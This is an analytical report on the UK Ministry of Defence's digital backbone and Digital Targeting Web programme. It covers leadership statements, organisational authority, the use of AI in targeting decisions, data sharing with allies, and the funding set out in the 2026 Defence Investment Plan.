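James's team introduced two tools in 2024 to deal with the wider problem. The Technology Reference Model was meant to govern digital spending, reduce duplication and show where capabilities were missing. Such models usually sort an organisation's technology into standard categories, so that a team requesting a new data store can see whether a suitable one already exists. The second tool, a set of dashboards, tracked outdated systems across defence. The RAF and Defence Digital led in reporting to them, which suggests that data from the rest of defence was less complete.

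Defence Digital also reported progress on the technology that would replace the silos. Its shared digital services could now run Secret work, and its data analytics platform had expanded across classifications. It had also delivered its first "code-low, deploy-high" capability, which lets developers write software on a less restricted network and install it on a more secret one. That could ease the skills shortage if developers can start useful work while they wait for the highest clearances. But The Stack reported in October 2024 that MODNet Evolve, the main contract replacement, was still rated red.

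James, the responsible official, chose which achievements to list and gave no figures for money saved or systems switched off. By June 2026 her team was using a dashboard to score critical systems against Cabinet Office criteria and show senior leaders the results, to help win money for repairs. She told the journalist Aldane (2026), in *'I worry about our ability to go fast enough'*, that buying "shiny new things" was often easier than migrating old systems but tended to add complexity. She wanted anyone bringing in a new system to say which old one the ministry would retire.

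## From 2025: the backbone as the base for the Digital Targeting Web

The ministry had designed the backbone in 2021 to serve almost everything it did, from combat to stock control. The Strategic Defence Review, published on 2 June 2025, gave the backbone a more specific military use by recommending a Digital Targeting Web, a set of connected services that would link sensors, deciders and effectors across the forces.

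In May 2026 POST, Parliament's science and technology office, gave an example of the web in use. A ground radar picks up a suspected enemy tank. The web shows a commander that a reconnaissance drone is nearby, the drone confirms the tank's position, and software matches the target to the best weapon in the area, such as artillery or an armed drone. The backbone beneath the web remained a separate programme under Defence Digital, and its delivery plans were behind schedule. POST warned that delays to the backbone might also delay the web.

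The new purpose made the backbone easier to judge, because it is much easier to time how long a ship's data takes to reach a gun crew than to say whether a backbone for everything works. In RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026, Noah Sylvia wrote that the web's second mission, arguably as important as faster targeting, was to organise the ministry's digital estate around a single operational use.

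### The keynote of September 2025

Hockenhull presented the Digital Targeting Web at DSEI on 9 September 2025, the week after Strategic Command became CSOC. He said that every part of the force had to be connected through the web, "built on a common digital foundation". He used the phrase "digital backbone" once. He described the web as "an ecosystem, an orchestration of infrastructure, products, and services", rather than a single platform or one supplier's software.

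This meant the ministry would make a series of smaller investments in the web, starting immediately and with significantly more in 2027, rather than sign a stand-alone contract. He also asked companies to regard their existing work for the ministry as part of the web's "brand". This approach reduces the risk of dependence on one supplier, which he had warned about in 2023, but it makes failure harder to spot because there is no single specification or delivery date to miss.

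He named four components: the Army's ASGARD and RAPSTONE, the Navy's Strike Net and the RAF's NEXUS. ASGARD is a digital system that helps soldiers find and attack targets at much greater distances, and the Army took a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. RAPSTONE is a programme to make the Army more lethal quickly. NEXUS was among the separate service systems that Knighton had listed in 2023, and calling it a component of the web did not connect it to the others.

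The services already had their projects, CSOC had a team to coordinate them, and there had been some early talks with industry. Hockenhull said the web was "already in flight" and described much of it in the present tense, including software that "fuses intelligence and targeting data". In the same speech he called the current targeting and command systems fragmented. The connected force was still a promise, with the web due to "transform the UK's warfighting capability by 2030". He did not say how many systems it would connect by then, or how much faster a strike would be.

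### 2026, 2027 or 2030

The government's own target was earlier. The Ministry of Defence promised more than £1 billion in a press release of 29 May 2025, *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*, and noted that the review recommended delivering the web by 2027. The government later accepted all the review's recommendations, including a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that people can use, in 2026.

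By December the commitment was looser. In *Military Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Pollard (2025) said the ministry was still defining what the first version would contain and had set no target date for full implementation.

The dates are compatible if 2027 means a first working web and 2030 means a web that has changed how the forces fight. But without a published definition of what must work in 2027, the ministry could meet that target with something quite small. Progress by spring 2026 was also small. Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin, who directed CSOC's Integrated Warfare Centre, told Janes in March that the UK Commando Force had tested a first version in Norway and that an "incremental uplift" would follow by the end of the year (Rozouvan, 2026, in *UK DIP 2026*).

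### More authority over targeting, less over the backbone

When he led Strategic Command, Hockenhull mostly had to persuade the services to buy compatible equipment. He told DSEI that Defence Reform, the government's reorganisation of the ministry, had made CSOC the lead command for targeting, with "the authority to design and implement coherence". The reform also put the Chief of the Defence Staff in charge of designing the whole force, through a new Military Strategic Headquarters. If CSOC and the Army disagreed about a drone's data links, the Chief could now decide for both.

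But the reorganisation also moved Defence Digital, which builds the backbone, out of Hockenhull's command and into the National Armaments Director Group, the part of the ministry that buys and supports equipment. The ministry does not appear to have announced a date for the move. Defence Digital was still in Strategic Command in early 2025. Hockenhull did not mention it when he described CSOC's responsibilities that September, which is weak evidence that it had already left.

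By 2026, the National Armaments Director Group was responsible for the web's overall design, while CSOC defined the boundaries of its services, according to *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, the Ministry of Defence's list of problems it wanted industry to help solve. Forte retired in June. In August, the ministry's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* announced that Dan Rodenhurst would succeed him, taking up a post in the Group in September.

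CSOC therefore led on what the web should do but depended on another organisation for the infrastructure. In November 2026 RUSI was still recommending that the web's leaders be given more authority and resources to align organisations, budgets and delivery. Hockenhull's claim of new authority was accurate for targeting, but that authority evidently did not cover everything the web needed.

### Artificial intelligence and the decision to strike

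Hockenhull expected AI to do much of the sorting and matching. He told DSEI that data would be critical to greater lethality: "You can't 10x lethality without it." The web's software would use AI to combine intelligence and targeting data faster and more precisely.

He was more cautious in an interview for Forces News' *UK must 'exploit' AI opportunities whilst remaining morally sound*. The exact date is uncertain, but he gave the interview as Commander of Strategic Command, so between May 2022 and the start of September 2025. He said AI was already helping analysts to identify targets faster and more accurately. He also warned that adversaries could use AI against British capabilities, and that British commanders might rely on systems they did not understand. "We make decisions which could involve people being killed," he said, so the forces had to know how the AI worked and what it was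 contributing to a decision.

That condition is difficult to meet at the speed he wanted. A commander with seconds to respond cannot examine how software identified a target, so the understanding has to come earlier, from testing that shows when the software is reliable. Air Marshal Suraya Marshall, who was Hockenhull's deputy at CSOC, spoke in *Keynote address* (Marshall, 2026) of compressing days and hours into minutes and seconds. She accepted that people nearer the fighting would have to take more of the decisions.

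The ministry gave mixed signals about how much humans would do. In the Challenge Book, it told industry that humans must "remain in the loop" and that AI should support their decisions rather than take them. Yet in the same month, CSOC's targeting team showed industry slides with the principle "automation by default, human by exception", according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a RUSI paper (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026). The two positions could be compatible if automation covers moving and sorting data while a person approves each strike, but the slogan does not specify this.

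The team also wanted legal, ethical and security checks to "accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues objected that safeguards are extra steps that take time, even when a machine carries them out. They are right, although software can still do some necessary checks much faster than an officer can, such as comparing a location with a list of protected sites.

### A British ship and a Dutch aircraft

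In his interview with The Record in mid-2026, Hockenhull said the usual description of the web, "any sensor to any shooter", was too narrow. He wanted "anybody's sensor to anybody's shooter", and imagined a Royal Navy system detecting a threat that a Netherlands Air Force aircraft then strikes. The problems in the Challenge Book and the RUSI paper on targeting show how much this short example involves:

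1. The ship detects the threat. It has to send the object's position, course and speed, the time of each measurement, and an estimate of what the object is. The clocks on the ship and the aircraft must agree, because a missile flying at 250 metres a second will be 250 metres from its expected position if one clock is a second out.
2. An officer, or software following rules that officers have approved, releases the data to the Dutch. Some of the data may be for British use only, and that restriction has to survive when software combines them with other information. The ministry wants access to depend on who is asking, when and for what purpose, and to apply to machines as well as people.
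3. A commander with the authority to do so orders the attack. The commander first has to establish that the target is a lawful one, consider the risk to civilians and friendly forces, and follow the rules of engagement, which set out when the forces may use their weapons.
4. The Dutch crew receive the target data. They need to know that the message really came from the ship, that nobody has altered it and that it is still current. Dutch rules must also permit the strike, and no other ally should be wasting a scarce missile on the same target.
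5. The crew report the result. The system keeps a record of the data and approvals so that investigators can trace any mistake.

Allies may disagree at the third and fourth steps. Tollast and colleagues warned that one country might rule out a target because of the danger to civilians while another's unconnected system marked it as legitimate. They wanted allies to align their targeting policies and procedures before a war, since there would be little time to do so during one.

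Hockenhull asked whether he would take action that might kill someone on the strength of another country's information, without reviewing it himself. He said there might be no time for a second check if a missile was on its way. Britain already accepted unreviewed information from some close partners and would have to do so "on a much larger scale".

An incoming missile over open sea is the strongest case for such trust, because the danger is immediate and few civilians are nearby. If the ship had found a missile launcher beside a town, the Dutch would have had more reason to check the information and perhaps more time. Hockenhull's argument for acting without a second review is therefore convincing for air defence, but much less so for planned attacks on land.

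### Protecting the data as well as the network

The Dutch example also illustrates the shift Hockenhull called the most important, from protecting individual networks to "protecting and controlling data wherever it moves". Traditional security puts a barrier around a network and largely trusts the people inside it. The Dutch pilot is outside the British network, so if the ship's report includes a secret intelligence source, the British must either withhold the whole report or have someone remove the sensitive part before sending it.

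Attaching the protection to the data instead lets each item carry its own encryption and rules about who may open it. The pilot's system could then read the missile's position but not the name of the source. Rear Admiral Paul Stroude, CSOC's director of capability, listed the necessary technology at DSEI in 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK digital targeting web minimum product due this year*. His list included "zero trust" systems, which check every user and device, including those already on the network, and gateways for moving data between levels of secrecy.

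This approach has limits in combat. The aircraft still has to prove its identity while an enemy jams its communications, and how to do that was one of the questions the ministry wanted industry to answer. The pilot also can't use encrypted data if the link fails.

Brigadier Jamie Balfour, the head of digital strategy at Defence Digital, told Rozouvan (2025) on 3 December 2025 that the forces' data were "exceptionally vulnerable as well as the network" that processed them (*UK MoD overhauling digital strategy amid concerns over ‘exceptionally vulnerable’ networks*). He gave no example or measurement, and said the ministry was doing a great deal of work to reduce the danger. Officials seldom describe their own systems this way. Hockenhull had told DSEI three months earlier that adversaries were probing the networks, but not that the networks were this exposed.

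Balfour expected the ministry to publish a new Digital and Data Strategy, updating the data strategy of 2021, by the end of June 2026. It is unclear whether the ministry has done so. When it announced Rodenhurst's appointment in August, it described his task in terms of the government's new investment plan and did not mention a new strategy. In November RUSI was still calling on the ministry to publish the web's technical design and standards, which companies need to make their products compatible with the web.

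On 25 March 2026, as Hockenhull's time in command was ending, his deputy, Marshall, said that CSOC's first job was to turn "a currently fragmented collection of systems and networks" into a coherent whole. This shows that she did not yet consider the systems joined up. However, her wording is so close to Hockenhull's in September that it may have been the command's standard line, so it does not prove that nothing had improved in six months.

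Marshall also made a point missing from his keynote. She said both sides in Ukraine had attacked communications, data links, cloud infrastructure and even power and cooling, so the backbone and the web would often be the enemy's primary target. The ministry had built its systems for efficiency, but she wanted spare capacity and several layers so that the forces could keep working after losing part of the network.

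### What the Defence Investment Plan pays for

The government set out the funding in the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), which it published on 30 June.

| Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| £5.5 billion | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Digital backbone |
| £420 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Backbone improvements that support the web, within the £5.5 billion |
| £1.8 billion | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Digital Targeting Web |
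| £740 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Connecting sensors, deciders and effectors, probably within the £1.8 billion |
| At least £17 billion | 2030 to 2035 | Backbone and web together |

In a written answer of 15 July to question 16678, published in UK Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026), the ministry clarified that the £420 million was part of the broader backbone programme and would pay for four urgent measures to make the backbone more resilient, covering cyber defence, cryptography and gateways. These areas are close to the weaknesses Balfour and Marshall had described. The rest of the £5.5 billion covers cloud platforms, secure networks, data centres and applications for office and military use. The ministry would need much of this even if it had no targeting web.

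Published summaries of the plan differ. The technology trade association techUK told its members that the £420 million brought the backbone's total to £1.8 billion, but that figure is for the web. techUK also counted the £740 million as an addition to the £1 billion announced in 2025. That may be right, since "more than £1 billion" plus £740 million is roughly £1.8 billion, but the ministry did not explain the calculation. Rozouvan, writing for Janes, called the whole £1.8 billion "additional" and counted the £420 million as funding for the web. The ministry did not describe the £1.8 billion as additional to the earlier money, and in its answer to Parliament it placed the £420 million in the backbone programme.

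The ministry's own figures do not quite add up either. Its spending summary gives £7.5 billion for the backbone and web together, but the separate amounts come to £7.3 billion, a gap too large to be explained by rounding.

Hockenhull, who was among those who had argued for the investment, welcomed it and thought the web should "supercharge" the rest of defence spending. He told The Record that uncrewed systems, on which the government planned to spend more than £5 billion over the same four years, are "largely data engines". He feared that much of that other spending would be wasted if the forces got the underlying architecture wrong.

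The plan's timetable is slower than the one he gave at DSEI. A first version of the Secret cloud, which the Ministry of Defence called the foundation of the web, was due later in 2026. But the ministry scheduled the web's "full operating capability" for 2030 to 2035, along with further work to replace legacy systems. Average annual spending on the backbone and web would rise from about £1.8 billion before 2030 to at least £3.4 billion afterwards. The ministry has not yet allocated the later money to particular programmes, and future governments will have to provide it.
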